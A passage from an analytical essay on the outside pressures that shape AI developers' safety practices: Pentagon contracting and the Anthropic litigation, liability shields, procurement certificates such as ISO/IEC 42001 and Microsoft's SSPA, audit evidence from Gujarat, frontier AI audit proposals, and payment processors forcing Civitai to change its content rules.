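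The two rulings differ more on the facts than on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, while the majority thought the Pentagon acted because of the refusal itself. On the majority's account, a developer can campaign freely for safety rules but can lose all its Pentagon business for writing one into a military contract.

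The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers. Many train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and any developer that releases new versions can change what its model refuses. If that ability is enough to create a risk of manipulation, the Pentagon could exclude a company over a common safety practice it objects to. But the Pentagon would have little reason to use the law against a company that accepts its terms.

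On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

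### What rivals and contractors did

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems a few days before the deadline. A few hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI agreed in principle to take Anthropic's place, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had received guarantees that the Pentagon would not use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons either.

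If those guarantees are as strong as Anthropic's terms, the norm survived the change of supplier. But Hegseth had just punished Anthropic for insisting on much the same terms, which is a reason to doubt that they are. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer.

The contract's wording matters more than either executive's opinion. OpenAI's national security lead said the company meant "all lawful use" to refer to the law as it stood when it signed the contract. Readers of Astral Codex Ten who studied the question doubted that the provision would work that way, according to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Department of War*. They also found that the existing rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of those rules at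 any time. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so a promise to obey the law and Pentagon policy does not rule them out.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their companies and filed briefs in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic. But as with Project Maven, the Pentagon had other willing suppliers.

Anthropic could refuse partly because it was not a typical defense contractor. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic and the Department of War* that if the company had given in, it would have lost the trust of its business customers and perhaps a large share of its staff. In the decision rule, keeping the limits protected both *R* and the part of *S* that came from private buyers. BigBear.ai, which depends heavily on the US government, would have had almost nothing to weigh against the Pentagon's demand.

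The government's lawyers cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as a sign that the label had done little harm. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had blocked the broader boycott. But the exclusion under the 2018 law stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it. The growth is therefore some evidence that a developer with many private customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business, but little evidence about whether it could survive a boycott by every Pentagon contractor.

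Those contractors had to decide quickly what to do about Claude. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers told the company they were worried about the government's actions. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

Lawyers at first advised contractors not to overreact. On March 2, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that an order under the 2018 law would not stop a contractor from using Claude for purposes unrelated to its federal work. JD Supra's *Don't Panic! How Federal Contractors Should Navigate the Anthropic Designation* noted that there was no procurement clause or compliance deadline yet, and advised companies to document each step. Later in March, Mayer Brown explained that if a formal order applied, a contractor would have three business days to report its use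 of the product and ten to report its plans for corrective action. The contractor could ask for waivers for individual programs.

By July, contractors faced demands to certify their position on Anthropic's products, although the legal basis for many of those demands was unsettled, according to Mayer Brown. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome told contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The law did not require them to stop entirely, but a contractor may find it cheaper to remove Claude everywhere than to prove which of its teams used it on which contract. The Pentagon's pressure can therefore end uses of Claude that the Pentagon has no legal power to prohibit.

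### Shields against lawsuits

A contractor that follows the Pentagon's wishes may also face less risk of being held liable in court. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that water pressure had held the outward-opening escape hatch shut. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court reversed the verdict.

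In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court defined the government contractor defense. A supplier can escape liability for a design defect in military equipment if it proves that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment met them, and that the supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The majority reasoned that military design involves trade-offs between safety and combat performance, which juries should not second-guess in suits against the manufacturer. It also reasoned that suppliers would pass the cost of those suits on to the government. Four justices dissented, including William Brennan, who objected that the Court was giving contractors a protection that Congress had declined to give them.

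For AI, the defense depends largely on what the government specified. If it orders a targeting system, sets error limits and approves the design after testing, the developer may have a good defense. The defense looks weaker for a general-purpose model that the government bought ready-made, because officials did not specify how it should behave. The duty to warn is useful because it rewards a developer for passing on bad test results. But it covers only dangers the developer knows about, so a company that runs few tests has less to disclose.

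The defense lowers *D* in the decision rule. Suppose a safety practice costs $2 million a year and would avoid $3 million a year in expected damages. A company without the defense adopts it. If the defense would defeat 80% of the claims, *D* falls to $600,000, and the contractor needs another reason to adopt the practice. Liability then depends mostly on whether the government's specifications called for the practice.

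The SAFETY Act of 2002 gives a different kind of protection to sellers of antiterrorism technology. Congress passed it after the September 11 attacks because it feared that enormous lawsuits would keep useful products off the market. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which reviews the evidence that its product works. If the department grants a "designation", the seller's liability for an act of terrorism cannot exceed the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and courts cannot award punitive damages. A higher level, "certification", also gives the seller a presumption that the government contractor defense applies. A plaintiff can overcome this presumption only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in the application.

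The SAFETY Act lowers a vendor's liability if the vendor accepts an official review and carries insurance, so it could improve the practices of a vendor that nobody else examines. But the review may miss important weaknesses. Evolv, which sells AI-based weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, has held a SAFETY Act designation. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission accused it of making false claims about how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing.

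The act covers only claims arising from events that the secretary of homeland security determines to be acts of terrorism, so it would not protect a company whose chatbot gave a soldier bad medical advice. It is more likely to help developers of tools that screen cargo or check identities, as some of BigBear.ai's products do.

### Europe's military exemption

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The Act justifies this exemption on the grounds that EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is better suited to regulating the conduct of war.

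The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells a drone-targeting system only to armies does not have to meet the act's requirements for that system. If it also sells the software to border police, the act covers the police version. The act also still covers a general-purpose model that a developer offers to businesses and consumers, even if an army uses it too.

The exemption therefore leaves the act with the least influence over the companies that depend most on military customers. A developer with a large civilian business has to follow the act's rules for its commercial models, and some of the resulting tests and documents may benefit its military users too. A specialist contractor has no civilian product from which to carry over those practices. Other laws still apply, including the laws of war and national procurement rules, but defense ministries usually interpret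 and enforce these themselves.

### Ethics rules written under pressure

Defense contractors have adopted norms together before, when their customer wanted them to. In 1985 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that 45 of the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors were under criminal investigation. Newspapers were also reporting on overpriced items, such as a $435 hammer. President Reagan appointed a commission, led by former deputy defense secretary David Packard, that urged contractors to police themselves. If they didn't, they would probably face more inspectors and stricter laws.

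Eighteen contractors drafted the principles of the Defense Industry Initiative in 1986, and 32 had signed them by July. Each promised to have a written code of ethics, train its staff in it, and let employees report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation. They also agreed to monitor their own compliance, tell the government about violations, share good practices with one another, and answer to the public through yearly reports.

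The initiative seems to have spread ethics programs. Codes, training and hotlines became normal at large contractors, and in 1991 federal sentencing guidelines began to offer lower fines to companies with effective compliance programs. It is harder to tell whether the contractors became more honest. In June 1988 investigators revealed Operation Ill Wind, an inquiry into bribery and the trading of confidential bidding information. It led to more than 60 convictions of contractors, consultants and officials. Some of the conduct predated the initiative, so the scandal is weak evidence that the promises failed.

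The record of self-reporting is more informative because signatories had specifically promised to report their own violations. In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that 138 of the Pentagon's thousands of contractors had made 325 voluntary disclosures of possible fraud since 1986, or about 40 a year. The government had recovered $290 million as a result, so some companies did report serious problems. But the low count could mean either that there was little fraud or that companies did not report it.

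A later case supports the second explanation. Boeing was a member of the initiative when it hired Darleen Druyun, an Air Force official who had discussed the job while overseeing its contracts. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle claims over the hiring and its misuse of a competitor's documents. One company's misconduct cannot show what the initiative achieved across the industry, and the largest members also had the most contracts to cheat on. Researchers could compare the emissions of Responsible Care members with those of other companies, but nobody has a similar record of undetected fraud.

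The initiative also had an advantage over Anthropic's limits, because its norms protected the Pentagon from being cheated. Even so, the government eventually stopped relying on promises. In 2007 the Justice Department complained that few contractors were disclosing fraud voluntarily. Since December 2008, federal rules have required contractors to report credible evidence of certain crimes related to their contracts, and a company whose leaders knowingly fail to do so can lose its right to bid.

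## Business customers, certificates and audits

A private company that buys AI has better reasons than a member of the public to ask whether it is safe. If a bank's chatbot gives away confidential records, the bank has to compensate its customers and answer to its regulator. The bank also negotiates before it signs, whereas someone who opens a free chatbot account can only accept the terms or leave. It can try the product on its own cases first, ask for test results, and refuse to buy without them.

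In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. In another survey they cite, only one business in five had a mature way of governing AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human oversight. Trout works for a company that insures such agents and therefore gains from buyers' worries. But if the surveys are roughly right, many buyers want safer products and don't know what to ask for.

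A buyer also worries about little beyond its own losses. Suppose, with invented figures, that two safety practices would each add $20,000 a year to what a bank pays for a model. Better data security would cut the yearly chance of a $2 million leak from 3% to 1%, saving the bank an average of $40,000 a year, so it is worth buying. Testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon would lower the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 10,000, which is worth $1 million a year to the public. But the bank would bear only $10 million of the damage, so the test is worth $1,000 a year to the bank, less than the $20,000 it costs.

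The buyer also needs some power over the vendor. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Losing one bank as a customer would do little harm to any of them, but much more to a vendor the size of Cohere. Business customers can therefore influence ordinary business-to-business vendors more easily than they can the most famous developers.

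### One purchase at Microsoft

Microsoft publishes the rules for its suppliers, so outsiders can follow most stages of a purchase. Suppose a small company wants to sell Microsoft an online chatbot. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), the company first fills in a profile stating what data it will handle and where, whether it uses subcontractors (which Microsoft considers a high-risk factor), and whether it supplies AI. An AI supplier is a "publisher" if it develops, owns or controls the system, and a "deployer" if it sets up or runs one, even if someone else built it.

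These answers determine what the company has to prove. Every supplier attests each year that it meets Microsoft's data protection requirements. An AI supplier must also meet a set of AI requirements called Section K and have an outsider confirm that it does. It can have an assessor check it against Section K or submit a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An online service normally also needs an information security certificate that covers the service Microsoft is buying.

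Microsoft gives each supplier a green or red status, and its purchasing software blocks a deal unless the status is green. A new supplier cannot start work until it has finished the process, according to Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance Program*. When Microsoft introduced Section K, it stopped issuing new purchase orders to existing suppliers that used AI until they complied, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *An Overview of Microsoft DPR, Its New AI Requirements*. The rules have since broadened. The previous version linked the ISO/IEC 42001 option to sensitive uses of AI, according to Drata's *Microsoft Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program v11 Overview*, while the 2026 guide requires outside confirmation from every supplier of an AI system.

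The contract can then make a supplier's answers binding. A buyer might ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, a deadline for reporting incidents, and the right to end the contract if the supplier loses a certificate. It may also ask for an indemnity, which moves losses from one company to the other but does not necessarily prevent harm.

Monitoring continues after the sale, and suppliers renew their compliance every year. If a supplier changes its profile and does not finish the new tasks within 90 days, its status turns red, and Microsoft may then remove it from the system that pays its invoices. Schellman, a firm that carries out such assessments, notes that since the 2026 version a supplier's status can also turn red if it fails to produce evidence Microsoft asks for.

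This is a strong form of *S* in the decision rule, because a supplier without the paperwork loses the whole account. A supplier also has little reason to suspect a bluff when software enforces the rule. But much of the process depends on suppliers' own statements, and a private buyer has fewer ways to catch a lie than the government does. An employee who reports that a vendor misled a private customer gets no reward under the False Claims Act.

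The process also mostly examines how a supplier is run. A buyer that wants to know how a model behaves has to test it, and Cohere, for example, lets its customers do so. But a bank will test a model on loan applications and fraud alerts, not on questions about biological weapons.

Open-weight developers can avoid these demands, much as they can avoid the government's AI clause. If a company builds a chatbot on Arcee's Trinity and sells it to Microsoft, the company has to get the certificate, not Arcee.

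### The carmakers' environmental standard

Large companies used certificates to influence their suppliers long before AI. The best-studied example is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in 1996. An outside auditor checks that a certified plant has an environmental policy, sets targets, measures its progress and corrects problems.

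In 1999 Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler, three of the largest customers in the car industry, told their direct suppliers to get certified to ISO 14001 by 2003. *The Adoption of ISO 14001 Within the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2007) followed 3,152 supplier plants in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Certification spread quickly among the American plants, from 116 in 2000 to 672 in June 2003, but only 861 of all the plants, or 27%, had a certificate by then.

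The study also gives no good evidence that the carmakers' order caused the rise. Plants that sold to the three companies had a higher certification rate than plants that did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Toyota gave preference to certified suppliers and Nissan asked its suppliers for environmental management systems, so plants in the comparison group faced pressure from customers too. Customer demand in general may therefore have mattered more than the comparison suggests.

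A weak penalty probably explains part of the failure. A plant that missed Ford's deadline could lose its preferred status, which put future business at risk but did not end its existing sales. Estimates of the cost of certification ranged from under $50,000 for a small firm to over $200,000 for a larger one, not counting any changes to the plant. Suppose certification costs a supplier $60,000 over a certificate's three-year life, or $20,000 a year, and Ford's orders bring it a profit of $500,000 a year (both figures are invented). Certification pays only if the supplier sees more than a 4% yearly chance of losing the orders without it. A supplier that had worked with Ford for decades might reasonably have thought the chance was lower.

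The carmakers had more success with a standard that protected their own products. By the time of the study, 62% of the plants had adopted QS 9000, a quality standard that the three companies had written themselves. QS 9000 dated from 1994 and so had more time to spread, but the carmakers had also previously punished suppliers for failing to meet quality standards. A faulty brake costs a carmaker money directly, while a supplier's dirty wastewater mostly harms the people who live near the plant.

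Suppliers were more likely to comply if they depended on their existing customers or belonged to a young company. Delmas and Montiel estimate that a plant assembling customized parts, which it could not easily sell elsewhere, had a 30% chance of being certified in 2002, compared with 23% for other plants. Plants whose parent company was no more than six years old had a 44% chance, compared with 25% for those with older parent companies, probably because a certificate helps to make up for a new company's lack of a track record. Plants with more customers outside the car industry were less likely to comply. *Greening the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel 2009), the published version of the research, also found that younger suppliers and those with specialized assets were more likely to respond.

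Plants that had to report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory were also more likely to get certified. Delmas and Montiel attribute this to closer public scrutiny. If they are right, customer pressure worked least well on the plants that were hardest for outsiders to watch, and it may also work poorly on low-profile AI developers. A young AI vendor trying to win its first large customers has more reason to get a certificate than an obscure one that already has enough business.

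### Whether certified plants polluted less

A certificate is useful to the public only if it makes the company behave better. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that ISO 14001 certification improved certified facilities' compliance with the law. In a companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, they compared emissions at more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones cut their pollution more than the others did. They adjusted for each facility's past emissions and legal record, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek a certificate.

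These results are better than those for Responsible Care, possibly because ISO 14001 requires outside audits and Responsible Care at first did not. Potoski and Prakash describe the standard's monitoring and sanctions as weak, so even modest outside checks may help.

Other researchers were less impressed. *Which Types of Environmental Management Systems Are Related to Greater Environmental Improvements* lists several studies on each side, with King, Lenox and Terlaak among the skeptics. The disagreement is understandable because the standard sets no limit on pollution beyond a commitment to obey the law and keep improving, and auditors do not consider a plant's environmental results when deciding whether to certify it. A manager can use the system to find leaks and wasted chemicals, or just write the required documents and leave the plant as it was.

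How much a company improves after certification may also depend on why it sought the certificate. Delmas and Toffel (2008) note that firms often adopt ISO 14001 because customers want it or because the firms expect them to. If the customer looks only at the certificate, a supplier has little reason to do more than the auditor requires. Plants that certified only to keep a contract could therefore improve much less than the average for all certified plants.

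AI has no equivalent of the plants' emissions reports, so nobody can yet test whether certified AI companies cause less harm than others.

### What AI certificates check

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the approach of ISO 14001 to AI. According to KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a company has to assess the risks of its AI throughout the system's life and the effects on individuals and society, document each risk, and link it to measures for controlling it. KPMG sells certification and describes its benefits favorably, but these requirements at least make a company consider people who are not its customers.

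The standard leaves most of the hard decisions to the company, including how much risk to accept. A developer could identify a danger to the public, write down why it considers the danger tolerable, and still pass the audit if its process meets the standard, even if its assessment is wrong.

A certificate may also cover less than its holder's name suggests. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced a certificate in November 2024 for four named services and passed a follow-up audit a year later with no findings against it. One of the services, Bedrock, gives customers access to models from many developers. The certificate is evidence of how AWS manages Bedrock but provides little information about how those developers trained their models.

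A SOC 2 report deals mainly with data. An accounting firm examines a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over privacy, confidentiality, availability and the accuracy of processing. In the more demanding version, Type 2, the accountants test whether the controls worked over a period of months. The report is useful to a bank about to hand over its customers' records, but a model could regularly give dangerous advice without breaching any of the controls.

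AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, which can also make certification a condition of insurance. It combines a policy review with technical tests of the agent, and covers subjects including security, reliability and harm to society. It therefore comes closest of the three to checking how a product behaves. However, it applies to the agent, which the seller has often built on another developer's model.

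| Standard | What an assessor examines | What can go unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company identifies, documents and manages AI risks | Whether the model is safe, and services outside the certificate |
| SOC 2 | Controls over data and systems | Most of what the model says or does |
| AIUC-1 | Policies and technical tests for an AI agent | How the developer of the underlying model trained and guarded it |

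There does not seem to be a reliable public count of how many companies held any of these in 2026. SOC 2 reports would be especially difficult to count because companies usually share them with customers in confidence. The supply of certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 is growing. In March 2026 BSI (2026), a British certification company, announced that it had become the first to win accreditation for the standard from American, British and Dutch authorities.

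ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, eight months after AWS announced its certificate. The standard sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and is meant to ensure that they are competent and rigorous. A competent auditor can still be dishonest, though, and the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor.

### Auditors in Gujarat

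An experiment in India shows how much that arrangement can matter. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. The system had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new license every two years and could lose it for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

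Plants could still shop for a lenient auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings without taking samples.

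In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to change the audit system for 233 plants picked at random from 473. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of an honest audit and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

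The researchers also took repeat readings at some plants in the old system and found widespread lying by auditors. Those auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors often reported figures just under the limit, presumably because a very clean result might have looked suspicious.

The table covers all pollutants measured at the end of the second year. The first three rows come from the researchers' estimates. The last row is calculated from those estimates, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

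| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings truly within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Chance that a passing result was true | 66% | 92% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Better auditors can't be the reason, because some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. The auditors already knew how to measure pollution but had lacked a reason to report it.

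About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the old system raised that group's average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

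The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had a separate effect. But the changes probably depend on one another. For example, an auditor with a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings. And if plants chose their own auditors, those auditors would still want a reputation for leniency, even if they faced repeat readings.

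Someone also had to act on the honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of the plants. A private buyer can't do that, but it can refuse to buy. Microsoft's purchasing software does something similar when it blocks a supplier with red status.

Duflo and colleagues name ISO 14001 as another system in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, and AI certification generally works the same way. The 29% rate of false reports in Gujarat does not necessarily apply to AI certificates, because Gujarat's auditors were competing on price in a market where everyone expected poor work, while a large certification company has a valuable reputation to protect. But a buyer cannot tell how accurate certificates are unless somebody repeats a sample of the audits.

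Microsoft may even have moved slightly in the wrong direction. It used to require suppliers to use its preferred assessors for the AI requirements, but Schellman reports that the 2026 guide dropped this rule. More assessors should lower prices and shorten waits, but the change also gives suppliers more freedom to look for a lenient one.

### The plan for frontier AI audits

In January 2026 a large group of researchers proposed outside audits much more demanding than any existing certificate (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). Auditors would check the safety and security claims of companies that develop frontier AI, which the paper defines as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. They would have secure access to confidential material such as the inner workings of models, training records and staff interviews.

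Their plan covers several dangers that business customers have little reason to pay to prevent. Auditors would examine deliberate misuse (such as cyberattacks), unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and wider social effects (such as addiction to AI). They would look at the whole company, including AI systems it uses internally and has never sold, which a customer such as a bank would not normally ask about.

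The proposal has four assurance levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best of current practice and would be the starting point for all frontier developers. At level 2, which the researchers recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, and the researchers call for pilots and technical work to make such audits possible.

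An audit would also expire when the facts it relied on changed. A boiler changes little from season to season, but a developer can alter a model overnight, so a yearly certificate could be out of date for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring between the deeper reviews, and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents.

Several of their recommendations resemble the reforms in Gujarat.

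| Change in Gujarat | Closest recommendation for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor |
| Payment from a central fund | Urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit |
| Repeat readings by independent engineers | Independent funding to check the quality of audits, and an official "auditor of auditors" |
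| Higher pay for accurate auditors | Accreditation that an auditor can lose |

The AI versions of these safeguards are mostly weaker or less definite. Standard terms make it harder to shop for an auditor, but a company that still chooses its own can avoid one known to be tough. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their licenses before the experiment, and many lied anyway. Checking the audits is probably the most valuable of the four safeguards, since it would show whether the others were working.

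Repeating an AI audit would be harder than repeating a pollution reading. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two teams testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks may honestly reach different conclusions because they use different prompts and tools. A second team could still rerun the first team's tests and check whether the first team had disclosed the bad results. Randomly assigning auditors would also be difficult while only a few organizations have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and some of them already work closely with the companies.

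A central fund raises the problem of who pays into it. Suppose a thorough audit of a vendor costs $500,000 and is worth $50,000 to each of its 40 largest customers (again, invented figures). The audit is worth $2 million to them together, but no single customer would pay for it. If all 40 shared the cost, each would pay $12,500, but each would prefer to let the other 39 pay and read the result for free. A buyer as large as Microsoft could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and charging its suppliers a standard fee.

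Brundage and colleagues give governments a part in six of their eight recommended next steps, rather than relying on customers alone. They want policymakers to set up the body that oversees auditors, give legal protection to researchers and auditors who act in good faith, and require audits in public purchasing, especially in fields such as health and defense. They also want governments to settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks. They would not rely on governments alone either, because governments may lack the expertise to keep up with the technology. Wan and colleagues had similar doubts about markets after rating developers' transparency. For many of the subjects that developers disclose least about, they did not expect market forces to bring improvement.

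Government purchasing could extend audits to defense contractors, but only as long as their main customer, the Pentagon, wants the results. If the Pentagon puts speed first, it may not wait for a level 2 audit.

Low-profile developers could also fall outside the plan because a model more than a year behind the best would not count as frontier AI, however many people had downloaded it. The best models improve so fast that a small company's model could meet the definition at release and no longer meet it a few months later, while people were still using it.

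## Cloud hosts, payment companies and model licences

A developer with no large customer still has suppliers, and any of them can refuse to serve it. It may rent computing power, keep its models on another company's website, sell through an app store, take card payments, or build on a model that someone else trained.

A supplier usually states its demands in its terms of use, which customers accept when they open an account. To enforce the terms, it has to find violations through its own checks or through complaints. It can then warn the customer and, if nothing changes, cut off the service. Suppliers do this mainly to protect themselves. A company that stores illegal material or processes payments for it risks prosecution and lawsuits, and reporters may ask why it kept the account.

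The decision rule needs a fifth term, *U*, to account for this pressure. *U* is the chance that a supplier cuts the company off for lacking a practice, multiplied by the profit the company would lose before it found a replacement.

Suppose a website earns $200,000 a month in profit, and checking what its users upload would cost $300,000 a year (invented figures). If its cloud provider dropped it and it found another within a week, it would lose about $46,000, so the checks would not be worth their cost even if it were certain to be cut off. If losing card payments instead halved its profit for nine months, it would lose $900,000. The checks would then pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a cut-off were above one in three.

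### A computing supplier that was easy to replace

Civitai is a website where people share models that generate images. Most of the models are adapters, small add-ons that teach an existing model a new style or subject, such as a celebrity's face. Users can download them or pay to generate images on the site.

Civitai was once difficult to shame. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), its founders refused to speak to the media, and the site had no contact page. When an artist complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai emailed him that his complaint had led users to make more such models.

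The company OctoML ran Civitai's image generator on servers rented from Amazon. In December 2023 the technology news site 404 Media published leaked messages from OctoML saying that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML then added a filter that blocked nude images, and soon afterward dropped Civitai, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Civitai announced a potential replacement within days and said that explicit images could return as soon as the next day.

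The episode changed Civitai's practices. On the day the investigation appeared, Civitai began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, and it added an automatic safeguard against sexual images of children. OctoML's staff had seen the problem before the public did, but the company ended the relationship only after the press reported the problem. Amazon's terms also ban illegal uses of its servers, but 404 Media reported no action by Amazon against either company.

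Payment companies did not always enforce their terms either. Stripe, a large payment processor, publicly refused to serve businesses that sold adult content, yet 404 Media found that it was processing payments for Civitai. Suppliers may therefore depend on journalists to detect violations, which is a serious weakness when journalists rarely examine the developer.

### Civitai loses its card payments

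Payment processors, which handle card transactions for businesses, are much harder to replace than servers. In January 2025 processors told the AI site Civitai to remove all sexually explicit material or lose the ability to take payments, as it later told its users (Civitai, 2025). Civitai tried to satisfy them with narrower restrictions. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

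This did not satisfy the card processor. On May 20 Civitai announced that card payments would stop on May 23, but the processor left a day early without warning. Civitai explained in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that it could not reverse its new rules because specialist processors required them before they would discuss taking it on as a client.

On May 22 Civitai banned every model and image depicting a real person. The ban covered private individuals and harmless pictures, and even fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban a requirement for continuing talks with payment partners. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent, which President Trump had signed that week. The American law probably made payment processors more nervous,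 but Civitai's ban went well beyond intimate images.

After losing card payments, Civitai turned to gift cards, cryptocurrency and other substitutes, but the number of users buying its on-site currency fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October it opened a separate site, Civitai Green, that excluded explicit material and took cards through Stripe. The main site kept its explicit material and continued without card payments.

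The payment processors got the ban on real people but not the complete removal they had first demanded. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that Civitai's own system rated 80% of the images posted in December 2024 as not safe for work, while adapters designed to copy particular people made up about 15% of all adapters. Civitai had much less to lose by giving up these adapters than by giving up the images, which the decision rule suggests is why it accepted only the ban.

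The processors also influenced developers they could never have contacted one by one. They did not have to identify these developers, because they could press the sites that hosted their work. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) counted 7,372 developer accounts behind the harmful image models it found on eight model-sharing sites, or hubs.

### Where the banned models went

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, but it had announced the ban in advance and left the models available to their uploaders for a short time. Users had already begun organizing to save copies. They uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, the best-known general-purpose hub, under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A separate website let people look up a deleted model and find its copy.

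That is about a tenth of the deleted models, but other copies may have existed elsewhere or on people's own computers. The ban still made the models harder to find for anyone who didn't know about the archive. In *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, 404 Media expected the ban to hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, at least temporarily.

The day after the milder April rules appeared, a large number of Civitai models were also copied to CivArchive, a site with no published content policy. By May 2026, 997 (12%) of the 8,318 harmful models that Wang, Xu and Lin found on CivArchive had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive.

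The number of new harmful models on Civitai itself barely fell, from 451 in April 2025 to 446 in May. This is weak evidence about the ban on depicting real people, which took effect only late in May. Wang, Xu and Lin also counted a model as harmful if it advertised anything that at least one major hub restricted, so most of the models they counted were for sexual images, many of which Civitai still allowed.

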